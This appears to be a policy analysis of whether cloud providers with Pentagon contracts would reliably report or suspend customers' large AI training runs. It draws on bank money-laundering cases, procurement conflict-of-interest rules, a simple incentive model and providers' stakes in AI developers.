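Large companies do sometimes lose government business. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts after finding that Boeing had held thousands of pages of documents belonging to its competitor Lockheed Martin. It also took about $1 billion of rocket launches away from Boeing and gave most of them to Lockheed. The suspension lasted 20 months, though the Air Force made exceptions for launches it considered urgent. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM, which stopped the company from getting new federal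 contracts for about a week.

The Boeing case suggests that the government can be strict when it has another supplier ready, as it did with Lockheed, which had a comparable rocket. A hyperscaler has competitors too, but the military can't move a classified system to one of them as easily as it can put a satellite on a different rocket. The threat of debarment would probably be most credible if it covered only new contracts and left existing systems running.

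### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that supports military operations. Pentagon rules restricted who could handle such data, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for the foreign engineers. Many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers and could not tell whether a command was harmful.

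Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts and followed its requirements. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Pentagon. The plan described escorted access but did not mention China. John Sherman, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, said he had not known about the arrangement and probably should have.

Within days of the first article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a review. In August he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, required it to pay for an outside audit, and opened a separate investigation into whether the engineers had done any harm. The Pentagon tightened its rules for cloud suppliers, and in December Congress banned people in China and three other countries from working on the Pentagon's cloud systems.

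There was no public fine, and Microsoft kept its place on JWCC. Nine months after the letter, the Pentagon agreed to the $9.69 billion deal for Microsoft licenses through Dell. The response may have been mild because few military offices could work without Microsoft's software. Another possible reason is that Microsoft broke no rule. If the Pentagon's requirements allowed escorts and did not require Microsoft to disclose where the engineers were, the fault lay partly with the people who wrote and approved those requirements.

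The arrangement is evidence against the idea that defense business makes a provider careful. Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to protect the Pentagon's data, yet it chose cheaper staffing that put engineers in China one step away from that data. The Pentagon's own inspectors missed the problem, and an outside journalist found it, as had happened with Unit 8200.

Six months after Hegseth wrote to Microsoft, he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, although the Pentagon depended on Claude as well. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude did not protect Anthropic when it refused what the Pentagon wanted, whereas Microsoft kept its business after correcting its mistake at once and accepting every demand. If other providers draw the same lesson, they may worry less about a lapse in checking customers than about refusing a Pentagon demand.

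## What bank compliance shows about gatekeepers paid by those they check

Banks are a closer comparison than exporters for compute providers under a safety scheme, because banks must keep monitoring customers they have already accepted, and report some of them to the government while still earning money from them. American banks have had parts of this duty since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and official investigators have examined several of the worst failures in detail.

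### From a cash deposit to a report

Suppose a small importer opens an account at an American bank and says it expects to receive about $20,000 a month, mostly by transfer. Two months later it deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four consecutive days. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and splitting deposits to avoid those reports is a crime.

The bank can tell the deposits are odd because it did *customer due diligence*, the banking version of KYC. When the importer opened the account, the bank recorded the importer's expected business and gave it a risk rating. *Transaction monitoring* software then compares each payment with that record and with known patterns of crime. The four deposits set off an alert, and an analyst either closes it or passes it on.

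If the bank finds no innocent explanation, it must file a *suspicious activity report*, a confidential report on a transaction that looks criminal, with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, normally within 30 days. The law shields the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. That secrecy would be hard to reconcile with a compute scheme that promises customers notice and an appeal. The bank may keep the account open after filing, so the report does not by itself stop further transactions.

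An internal compliance office runs these steps and should be independent enough to refuse business the sales staff want. Auditors test its work. A bank regulator inspects the whole system and can order changes, fine the bank, limit its growth or, in extreme cases, try to close it.

The bank employs everyone in this chain except the examiners. Its compliance office brings in no revenue, and the bank loses revenue whenever the office closes an account.

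### HSBC and its sister banks

In December 2012, London-based HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.92 billion. It also signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file criminal charges but do not pursue them while the company reforms. The Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* describes two failures in which HSBC's American bank was supposed to check other parts of HSBC.

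HSBC Mexico was one of the largest Mexican customers of its American sister bank. From 2006 to 2009 the American bank gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, despite evidence of serious money laundering there, and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the American bank. The parent company knew that HSBC Mexico's controls were weak but did not tell the American bank. The American bank's compliance office was also badly understaffed, and a 2012 Senate investigation found that the head of the office complained to directors about this in 2007 and lost her job soon afterwards.

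The other failure concerned sanctions. HSBC's foreign affiliates sent about $660 million through American banks for customers in Iran, Cuba and other sanctioned countries, often after deleting the names that would have triggered a check. In July 2001 the chief compliance officer of HSBC's American bank confronted the group's head of compliance, who gave assurances that his office would not support blatant evasion. The American bank kept complaining until 2006. Group compliance told the foreign affiliates to stop, but HSBC let them continue for three more years by granting exceptions to its own policy. The exceptions let the affiliates keep the customers, though the Justice Department does not give a motive for granting them.

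The American compliance staff saw the problem early but had no authority over the colleagues causing it. A hyperscaler that had to check its own research division would be in a similar position.

### Danske Bank's separate branch

Danske, Denmark's largest bank, acquired a branch in Estonia in 2007 with several thousand customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries. From 2007 to 2015, €200 billion passed through these customers' accounts, according to Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). News reports often describe all of that money as suspicious. The law firm, which Danske had hired, expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but had no accurate estimate. By September 2018 investigators had examined about 6,200 customers and found the vast majority suspicious. The branch had filed suspicious activity reports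 on only 653 of roughly 10,000 customers.

Danske received warnings almost at once. In 2007 the Estonian regulator published a critical inspection report, and Russia's central bank warned, through the Danish regulator, of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". The board acted on neither warning, according to ACAMS's *Danske Bank Alleges Former Staff Knowingly Assisted Money Launderers*.

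The next year Danske dropped a plan to move the branch onto the group's computer system because it would cost too much and take too many people. Headquarters' monitoring software therefore never covered the branch. Many of the branch's customer files were also in Estonian or Russian. For years managers in Copenhagen believed that good local controls offset the risk. The business also looked attractive because it involved almost no lending and tied up little of the bank's capital.

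In July 2013 a bank that processed dollar payments for Danske's Estonian branch ended the relationship because the branch had so many foreign customers. Danske's head office in Copenhagen reviewed the business but took no action until Howard Wilkinson, a British trader at the branch, reported his concerns that December, according to KYC360's *Lessons for financial crime professionals*. Internal auditors confirmed early in 2014 that the controls had failed, but Danske did not close the last accounts until early 2016. The board's minutes for June 2014 record that the chief executive, Thomas Borgen, advised against a fast exit because it might lower the price if Danske sold the business. Wilkinson's lawyer says in Whistleblowers Blog's *A Whistleblower Exposed Money Laundering at Danske Bank's Estonian Branch* that Danske made Wilkinson sign a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

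In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about the branch, and forfeited about $2 billion. Bruun & Hjejle had concluded in 2018 that the board, its chairman and Borgen had not breached their legal duties to the bank. If that conclusion is right, a company can ignore its gatekeeping duties for eight years without any of its leaders being liable to the company.

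Like a classified cloud region, the Danske branch had its own computers and staff, and headquarters could not easily look inside. Danske's arrangement came from a wish to save money, which a cloud provider could fix, but the law keeps a provider's headquarters out of a classified region.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, is the American arm of a Canadian group. In October 2024 it became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay just over $3.1 billion, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *TD Bank fined US$3bn for BSA failings* (2024).

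TD deliberately excluded some types of payment from its automatic monitoring, including domestic electronic transfers between banks and most checks. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored, according to court documents that Westfair Online summarized. One criminal network moved more than $470 million through TD's branches, largely in cash, and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000.

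TD Bank's internal auditors and its regulators repeatedly warned that the monitoring was inadequate. Senior executives instead prioritized a rule they called the "flat cost paradigm", according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The rule barred budgets from growing from one year to the next, and Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks* (2024) notes that this included the anti-money-laundering budget. Meanwhile, TD's profits and risks grew.

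Nobody at TD had to decide to protect a particular criminal for its controls to fail. At all three banks, ordinary commercial motives were enough to defeat the controls for most of a decade. A cloud provider could likewise neglect its usage logs by never hiring enough people to read them, whether or not it sold anything to the Pentagon. For someone designing a compute scheme, an underfunded compliance office is therefore at least as pressing a worry as a provider doing favors for the military.

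However, these famous failures don't show how often banks do the job well, because a bank that turns away a drug cartel doesn't make the news.

### Whether HSBC was too big to prosecute

HSBC's $1.92 billion penalty was a record, but one analyst put it at about five weeks of the bank's income. The government prosecuted no HSBC executive or employee. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives an unusually detailed account of how the government reached that result. The report followed three years of requests and subpoenas and is based mostly on internal Treasury emails.

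In September 2012 the Justice Department's money laundering section recommended that HSBC plead guilty. A plea would have forced the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to consider a hearing on whether to revoke HSBC's American charter. On September 10 Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial panic. The next day British regulators told American officials on a conference call that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a global financial disaster.

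When senior Justice officials asked for more information about the consequences, the Treasury told them it could not offer a meaningful assessment. On November 7 Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives and offered the deferred prosecution agreement. The offer was supposedly take-it-or-leave-it, with a deadline one week away, but negotiations went on for nearly five weeks and HSBC won changes. Under the draft, for example, a failing compliance score would cancel an executive's whole bonus for the year. In the final text, this rule applied only to senior executives, and a failing score "could" cancel the bonus.

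Holder told senators in March 2013 that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so could harm the economy. In May he said he had been misunderstood and that banks "are not too big to jail".

The House staff concluded that Holder and his colleagues had overruled their own specialists out of fear for the financial system. Their evidence was limited, because the emails record what Treasury officials heard from the Justice Department, which handed over no documents of its own. Republicans were also writing about a Democratic administration in an election year. The full committee never adopted the report, though no member dissented from it, according to Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*. But Holder's first statement supports the staff's conclusion, and the sequence of events fits it. Fear of the consequences clearly influenced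 the decision, even if other reasons did too.

That fear was reasonable. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

Later cases suggest that the government had more options than it thought in 2012. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to sanctions violations in 2014, paid almost $9 billion and kept its American licenses, because prosecutors and regulators had agreed on the consequences in advance. TD also stayed open after its guilty plea. The OCC capped the total assets of TD's American banks at their existing level of about $434 billion, which hurt shareholders without endangering depositors.

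If a hyperscaler breaks a safety rule, the Pentagon could warn of a disaster, as Osborne and the British regulators did, and prosecutors would have no way to judge that warning for themselves. The military would therefore have to work out in advance which penalties would leave its systems running. In HSBC's case, officials began asking about the consequences only after the specialists had made their recommendation.

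### BCCI and the CIA

HSBC, Danske and TD had no known intelligence role that affected their cases. Two other banks more closely resemble a cloud company that sells to intelligence agencies.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, operated in about 70 countries until regulators shut it down in July 1991 for massive fraud. It had laundered drug money and secretly bought First American, a large banking company in Washington, although American regulators had insisted that the two stay separate.

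*The BCCI Affair*, Kerry and Brown's 1992 report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, found that by early 1985 the CIA knew more than anyone else in the government about BCCI's plans in the United States. The CIA passed this information to the Treasury and the OCC, neither of which was responsible for First American's parent company. It did not tell the Justice Department or the Federal Reserve, which was responsible for that company. The CIA also kept using both BCCI and First American for its own operations after learning that BCCI was corrupt.

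When Congress began asking questions, the CIA sent an official to brief it who did not know the names of BCCI's shareholders, according to the report's chapter *BCCI, the CIA and Foreign Intelligence*. One shareholder was Kamal Adham, a former head of Saudi intelligence. He had been the CIA's main contact in the Arab Middle East and was the key figure in the secret purchase of First American. The official also seemed not to know about the CIA's main reports on the bank. In July 1991 the agency's director admitted that two documents existed, which only the Senate intelligence committee could hold.

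The more dramatic claims have weaker support. Journalists reported that William Casey, the CIA's director in the 1980s, had met BCCI's founder repeatedly, but Kerry and Brown could not determine whether he had. *Time* magazine, relying heavily on unnamed sources, reported in 1991 that the bank ran a "black network" that engaged in spying and violence. The Senate investigation also did not prove that the CIA asked regulators or prosecutors to spare the bank, which is the claim that matters most for gatekeeping. Prosecutors in Florida charged BCCI with laundering drug money in 1988. It pleaded guilty in 1990, paid about $15 million and stayed open for another 18 months, but timid prosecutors and a poor understanding of the bank could explain that outcome even if the CIA did not intervene.

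Kerry and Brown documented an agency that knew about the crimes of a company it depended on, told the wrong officials and remained a customer. An intelligence agency that rents chips might similarly learn that its provider was hiding large training runs, but say nothing because an inquiry could expose the agency's own work.

### Riggs Bank

Riggs, a bank in Washington, held accounts for many foreign embassies and for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Its largest customer relationship was with the rulers of Equatorial Guinea, whose accounts held up to about $700 million.

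Senate investigators reported in 2004 that Riggs Bank had disregarded its anti-money-laundering duties since at least 1997 and had at times actively helped with suspicious transactions. Its regulator, the OCC, warned it frequently, but the bank's managers ignored the warnings to keep rich customers. For Pinochet, the bank set up offshore companies, changed the names on his accounts and hid the relationship from examiners. The human rights group Equipo Nizkor reproduces the investigators' report.

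The investigators also blamed the regulator, the OCC, for being too tolerant of the bank and too slow to use its powers when the same faults came up again. The OCC's chief examiner at Riggs had advised against formal action in 2001, and the next year he took a job at the bank. The investigators thought he had become more of an advocate for Riggs than an independent regulator. They did not show that he had been lenient in return for the job.

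In January 2005 Riggs Bank pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions and agreed to pay a $16 million fine (Justice Department, *Riggs Bank Enters Guilty Plea and Will Pay $16 Million Fine*, 2005). Earlier civil penalties brought the total to $41 million (O'Hara, *Riggs Bank Agrees to Guilty Plea and Fine*, 2005).

The evidence for the intelligence connection comes from journalism. Four weeks before the plea, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Riggs had a long relationship with the CIA and that some of its executives had held security clearances. Lawyers told the newspaper that this could complicate prosecuting the executives. That is plausible, since defendants can demand secret evidence that the government would rather not reveal. But neither the Senate report nor the guilty plea attributes the OCC's tolerance to intelligence work, and the examiner's career move is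 a simpler explanation for at least part of it.

It is well documented that Riggs's regulator grew too close to the bank. The evidence that intelligence agencies protected Riggs is only suggestive, so the case doesn't prove that such agencies shield their suppliers.

### Too many reports

A gatekeeper can also fail by reporting too much. The economist Előd Takáts explained how in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper.

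In his model, the bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each payment is, but it can't convey all of that knowledge in a report. The government investigates some of the reports. It fines the bank for not reporting a payment that turns out to be money laundering, while the bank loses very little by reporting an innocent customer.

As a simplified example, suppose a report costs the bank $50 to write, the fine for missing a crime is $1 million, and the authorities discover one missed crime in ten. Not reporting a payment then costs the bank an average of $100,000 times the probability that the payment is criminal. The bank saves money by reporting any payment with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, that threshold falls to one in 20,000.

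More reports can then lead to fewer arrests. Say that 100 of a bank's payments are criminal and that investigators have time for 500 reports. If the bank reports only its 500 most suspicious payments, and 60 of them are criminal, investigators can find all 60. A frightened bank might report 10,000 payments, including 90 of the criminal ones. If investigators can't tell the reports apart and pick 500 at random, they would find four or five criminal payments on average.

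Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example above, a $950 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000. If the fine stayed the same, the bank would then report only payments with at least a 1 percent chance of being criminal. He also argued that American experience fitted the model, because reports rose sharply after penalties increased in the early 2000s while prosecutions for money laundering fell. That is only a correlation, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. Reports have continued to rise, and American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023.

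The model probably understates the value of having many reports. Investigators who already have a suspect can search old reports for that person's name, and software can now rank reports in a way that was difficult in 2007.

Compute providers would have less reason to over-report if the duty to report depended on how many FLOP a run used. Each report would state the size of the run, so officials could start with the largest. Over-reporting would again be a problem if providers had to report anything "suspicious" and faced a heavy fine for missing it. They might then report every customer with a foreign investor, and a regulator with a few dozen staff could overlook a run that mattered.

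### Customers that banks refuse

A bank would often rather drop a risky customer than report it. If a money transfer business brings in $5,000 a year and costs $8,000 a year to monitor, the bank loses money even if the business never breaks a law. Banks call dropping a whole class of such customers "de-risking".

The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because those customers drew closer scrutiny from regulators. In Britain, Barclays moved in 2013 to close the accounts of most of its money transfer customers, including a company that many Somali families relied on. HSBC had been too lax with drug money, but within a year of its American settlement it had become so cautious that it asked more than 40 diplomatic missions in London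 to find another bank, which left consulates without one.

Officials have sometimes encouraged this informally. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the Justice Department investigated banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Bank regulators had also circulated lists of high-risk businesses that included legal ones, such as payday lenders and gun dealers, some of which then lost their accounts. Defenders said that the operation targeted fraud and that banks made their own decisions. Even if both claims are true, the payday lenders had no order they could challenge in court.

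De-risking matters for a compute scheme because a cloud provider would make much the same calculation as a bank. A university group in Jakarta that rents 800 chips for two months would bring a hyperscaler perhaps $5 million, enough to justify a careful check. A group that rents 20 chips might not bring in enough, and if the rules made the provider responsible for small customers as well, it could refuse everyone from a list of countries it considers risky. A high threshold that exempts small customers would protect them better than an instruction to treat them fairly.

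### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks. A Somali money transfer company that loses its bank will have a hard time finding another, but it has far more alternatives than a large AI developer turned away by a hyperscaler.

Having so few hyperscalers also makes penalties less credible. Regulators closed BCCI, and a larger bank absorbed Riggs a few months after its guilty plea, because the financial system could manage without either. Every hyperscaler would be like HSBC, too important to shut down. But a regulator with only four main companies to watch could know each far better than the OCC could know a thousand banks.

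Payments usually leave traces in more than one place. When Danske's branch sent dollars abroad, other banks handled them too, and one of those banks grew uneasy and stopped doing so months before Wilkinson wrote his report. But a training run can take place entirely inside one provider's data center, with no second provider involved that might object.

In other respects compute is easier to police than money. Nobody can tell from a transfer of $50,000 alone whether the money came from selling cocaine, and Bruun & Hjejle point out that proving money laundering usually takes more information than a bank has. A provider that missed a very large run would have a harder time explaining why, since its own bills would have shown the chip-hours.

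Bank supervisors also have half a century of case law, trained examiners and files on earlier offenders, and some supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks. The OCC had nearly all of these advantages at Riggs, a medium-sized bank near its headquarters, but the bank's violations still went on for about seven years. No agency yet inspects cloud companies for unreported training runs.

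## Testing whether defense business changes a provider's decisions

The bank and export cases don't isolate the effect of defense business, because too many other factors could explain their outcomes. Testing for that effect requires a claim that evidence could refute. One such claim is that a provider with defense business treats two customers differently, even when they trigger the same warning and bring in the same profit, if officials would resent action against one or welcome action against the other.

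### A model of the decision

Suppose a provider discovers a large training run that its customer should have declared. It can report or suspend the run, or it can do nothing. A provider that cared only about money would act if:

p·F + R > M + g·D

The left side is the expected cost of doing nothing, and the right side is the expected cost of acting. All the figures here are invented:

- p, the chance that the regulator catches the provider if it does nothing, is 5 percent.
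- F, the fine, is $300 million.
- R, the damage to the provider's reputation from doing nothing, is $40 million.
- M, the profit the provider loses by acting, is $50 million.
- D, the value of the provider's defense business, is $1 billion.
- g is the change in the chance of losing that business if the provider acts.

Doing nothing costs $15 million + $40 million = $55 million, whoever the customer is. The cost of acting varies with g:

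| Customer | g | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no connection to the government | 0 | $55 million | $50 million | Acts |
| Works for the Pentagon | 3% | $55 million | $80 million | Does nothing |
| Officials want it cut off | −3% | $55 million | $20 million | Acts |

The direction of the bias depends on who the customer is. Acting against the customer that officials want cut off is $35 million cheaper than doing nothing, compared with $5 million for the ordinary customer, so the provider would act on much weaker evidence. A study that measured only a provider's average strictness could miss both effects because they would partly cancel out.

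Defense business matters most in close cases. With these figures, the provider stops acting once g exceeds 0.5 percent. If the customer brought in only $10 million of profit, g would have to exceed 4.5 percent before the provider stopped acting.

Hyperscalers get less than 1 percent of their cloud revenue from the Pentagon's main cloud contract. This is only partly reassuring, because that share doesn't appear in the model's inequality. A company that could easily survive losing all its defense business may still prefer not to accept an expected loss of $30 million over one customer.

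If the customer has broken no rule, the provider faces no fine or embarrassment for keeping it, so the left side is zero. Ignoring any bad publicity from the refusal, the provider would drop a customer worth $50 million only if doing so reduced the chance of losing its defense business by more than 5 percentage points. For a research group worth $1 million, a reduction of just over 0.1 points would be enough. This fits the decision by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to keep supplying Anthropic, and it suggests that small customers are at greater risk of being dropped.

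The provider would act against the Pentagon's contractor only if the fine exceeded $800 million or the chance of getting caught exceeded about 13 percent. Either change would also make the provider quicker to act against the customer that officials dislike.

The model treats a company as one person who knows g, but in practice a compliance officer or a sales manager guesses it, perhaps badly. The model also begins after the provider has noticed a warning sign. TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored, so its staff never had warnings about those payments to consider. A test of whether defense business changes a provider's decisions must therefore also compare how closely providers monitor different customers.

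### Whether defense work makes a company more careful

Critics expect military work to lower technology companies' standards. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organizations had used talk of an arms race to replace established safety standards with vaguer ones, which helped speed up military adoption of AI. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military contracting, argued in 2024 that the Pentagon's demand for AI and cloud services had drawn the largest technology companies into the military-industrial complex. Neither argument is about reporting training runs, but if they extend to compute providers, a provider may come to see a military customer's project as too important to delay.

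Some statistical evidence suggests that the government treats important military suppliers leniently. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) examines how share prices reacted to press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military procurement. Prices fell significantly on average, but they fell less for the 100 largest defense contractors than for smaller ones, even after adjusting for company size. Investors apparently expected the government to be more lenient with the suppliers it used most, although share prices reflect only what investors believed.

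Defenders reply that a company with cleared staff and secret contracts has better security, faces more audits and has more to lose from a scandal. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance*, by Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, supports a general version of this view. The study matched US government contracts awarded from 2000 to 2020 with Labor Department records of wage theft, such as unpaid overtime. Companies had fewer violations and smaller penalties after winning contracts, and the improvement was greater where internal controls had been weak. Contractors also had to correct their published accounts less often, which suggests that the government's demands had improved their overall record keeping. To check that the government wasn't just choosing well-run companies, the researchers looked separately at companies winning their first contract.

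The result may partly reflect who gets inspected, because the Labor Department can record only the violations it finds. *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority* (Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi, 2026) found that the department's workplace safety inspectors check Pentagon contractors less often under fixed-price contracts and more often under contracts that reimburse their costs. The paper attributes the less frequent checks partly to the extensive vetting before a fixed-price award, which reassures other agencies. Wage inspectors belong to a different office and may behave differently. But cloud companies sell mostly at published prices, so a compute regulator might also assume that the Pentagon had already vetted them, which would lower p.

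Wage theft also differs from a suspicious training run because the Pentagon gains nothing when a contractor underpays its workers, but may gain a great deal when a contractor's training run continues. The study is therefore better evidence of how careful a provider is in general than of how it treats defense customers.

#### More to lose

The defenders' point about having more to lose can go into the model. A provider that the regulator catches doing nothing may lose defense business as well as paying the fine. If h is the share it would lose, the provider acts when:

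p·F + R + p·h·D > M + g·D

*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) provides an estimate of h. According to Chircop and colleagues, it found that the government cut the dollar volume of a company's contracts by around 15 percent after a fraud investigation, even when the case ended in a settlement. If h is 15 percent and the other figures stay the same, the extra term is 5% × 15% × $1 billion = $7.5 million, which raises the cost of doing nothing to $62.5 million. The provider would then act as long as g was no more than 1.25 percent, instead of 0.5 percent. It would still do nothing about the Pentagon's contractor, because acting would cost $80 million.

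Defense business now appears on both sides of the inequality. It makes the provider more careful if p·h, which is 0.75 percent here, is greater than g, and less careful if g is greater. For an ordinary customer g is zero, so defense contracts give the provider an additional reason to act, as the defenders argue. For a customer whose work the Pentagon wants, g could easily exceed 0.75 percent, which would make the provider less careful, as the critics argue.

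The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different customers in mind. But the estimate of h probably makes the defenders' case look stronger than it is. The fraud allegations were about companies' dealings with the government, so officials had been wronged themselves. They would have less reason to punish a provider for being lenient with the Pentagon's own contractor, so h is likely to be lowest where g is highest. Karpoff and colleagues' results also suggest that h may be smaller for a supplier as large as a hyperscaler.

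### What procurement law counts as a conflict

US procurement officials have long had to decide when a contractor's other business makes it unreliable. They call it an organizational conflict of interest when that other work could impair the contractor's objectivity or give it an unfair advantage. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Government Accountability Office first set out the three recognized classes of conflict in a 1995 decision, and federal purchasing rules imply these classes without stating them. *How FAR Council's Proposal May Revamp Conflicts Reporting* (Sacilotto and Howard, 2025) reports that Congress ordered clearer rules in 2022, mainly out of concern about conflicts between contractors' government and private work. The Pentagon and two other agencies published draft definitions in January 2025 (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, Federal Register, 2025).

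*Impaired objectivity* fits a compute provider best. Under the draft, a contractor's objectivity is impaired when it has, or may have, an interest that gives it a reason to be less than impartial in its advice or work for the government. Examples include a contractor that evaluates its own products, or those of an affiliate or competitor, and one that helps an agency with enforcement while assisting the companies under investigation. A hyperscaler is in much the same position if it estimates the size of a customer's training run for a regulator while selling that customer the computing power.

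*Biased ground rules* exist when a contractor's work on one government contract influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. For example, the Pentagon might hire a hyperscaler to help write the security standard for its next cloud contract, and the company might include features that only its own data centers have. If a contractor helps an agency write regulations that the contractor may later have to follow, the draft classifies the conflict as impaired objectivity instead. A provider paid to advise on the standard utilization figure for FLOP estimates would fall into that category, since a lower figure would mean fewer reports.

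The third class, *unequal access to information*, covers only information that came from the government, directly or indirectly, and that would help the company win a contract. It would not cover what a provider learns about its customers from their chip-hours, because that information comes from the provider's own business. The class could apply if a regulator pooled usage records to catch developers who split a run among several clouds, and then shared the totals with providers. Each provider could then work out how much its competitors were selling to the same customer, and might use that information in its next bid.

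The three classes are useful for finding conflicts, but the rules would seldom bind a gatekeeper. They apply to companies working under a government contract, and a provider that reports training runs because a law requires it has no contract for that task. The draft also exempts subcontracts for commercial services, which could include cloud services that an agency buys through a reseller.

The draft also sets a standard of proof that a compute scheme could borrow. An official should have hard facts before disqualifying a company, not just "mere innuendo and supposition" or a theoretical chance that it could act in bad faith. Those facts can be about the relationship itself, such as an ownership stake or a contract with the customer, so the official doesn't have to show that the company has already given biased advice.

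These definitions are not yet settled. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, the government's 2025 rewrite of its purchasing regulations made only light changes to the existing conflict rules, and the January draft was still pending. In September 2026, the council in charge of the regulations proposed a new version of the part containing those rules, according to the firm's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Comments closed on October 19.

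### Stakes in AI developers

Hyperscalers have a much larger financial interest in some of the developers they would have to check than in the Pentagon. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offering price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares, and it held about 27 percent of OpenAI after that company's October 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth about $135 billion.

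In the invented case, acting against the Pentagon's contractor put an expected $30 million of defense business at risk. Amazon would lose the same amount if Anthropic's share price fell by about 0.02 percent. If Amazon reported an undeclared Anthropic training run and the price fell by even 1 percent, Amazon would lose $1.6 billion on paper, more than the value of all the defense business in the model.

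Anthropic is also a very large customer. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, or roughly $11 billion a year, and about $121 billion with Google over a little more than seven years, or roughly $17 billion a year. Even the deliberately high estimate of Amazon's defense and security business, including secret work, was $3.9 billion a year. Anthropic owes the money "regardless of actual usage", so a week without usage would not by itself reduce what Amazon receives, though Anthropic might dispute the bill if Amazon had suspended the service.

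Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which limits their control over the company, but they still gain if its value rises. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that this creates conflicts that are hard to foresee or reduce. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, has said the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

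Competition creates the opposite incentive. Google sells Gemini models to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon sells Nova models. Suppose Google suspended an Anthropic training run, the delay reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, and some customers moved to Gemini. Google would bear only 13.4 percent of the loss, or $1.34 billion, and would gain overall if the new Gemini business was worth more than that. As a gatekeeper, Google would also learn the size and timing of a competitor's training runs. Anthropic already warns investors that cloud providers may gain insights into its operations that help their own products. A developer without a hyperscaler among its shareholders would face a greater risk, because the provider would gain from its delays without sharing the loss.

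A provider that checks its own models has no such balance, because it bears the whole cost of any delay it imposes.

Cloud providers' in-house models and their stakes in AI developers are, by size alone, a more serious conflict of interest than their defense business. They also affect a larger share of the training runs that matter, since the developers involved train some of the biggest models.

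Defense business still deserves separate attention because it is harder to see and could also influence regulators. Anyone can read about Amazon's stake in Anthropic in a prospectus, but much of Amazon's intelligence work is secret. A regulator owns no shares in Anthropic, but its government's military relies on Amazon's cloud, which could make the regulator reluctant to punish Amazon.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

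Most of the evidence that could test the claim is in the files of providers and agencies.

| Evidence | Would support the worry | Would count against it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of similar warnings that lead to a refusal, report or suspension, by type of customer | Less action on defense customers, more on customers officials dislike | Similar rates for all | Providers |
| Time each customer gets to explain a warning | Longer for defense customers | No difference after allowing for complexity | Providers |
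| Utilization figures used to estimate FLOP | Lower for defense customers just under a threshold | The same method for everyone | Providers |
| Requests from officials without a legal order | Providers usually comply | Providers usually ask for an order | Providers and agencies |
| Staff who can overrule a compliance decision | Federal sales managers do so | Nobody with a sales target can | Providers |
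| Penalties for similar violations, by the provider's share of government work | Lighter for important suppliers | No pattern | Regulators |

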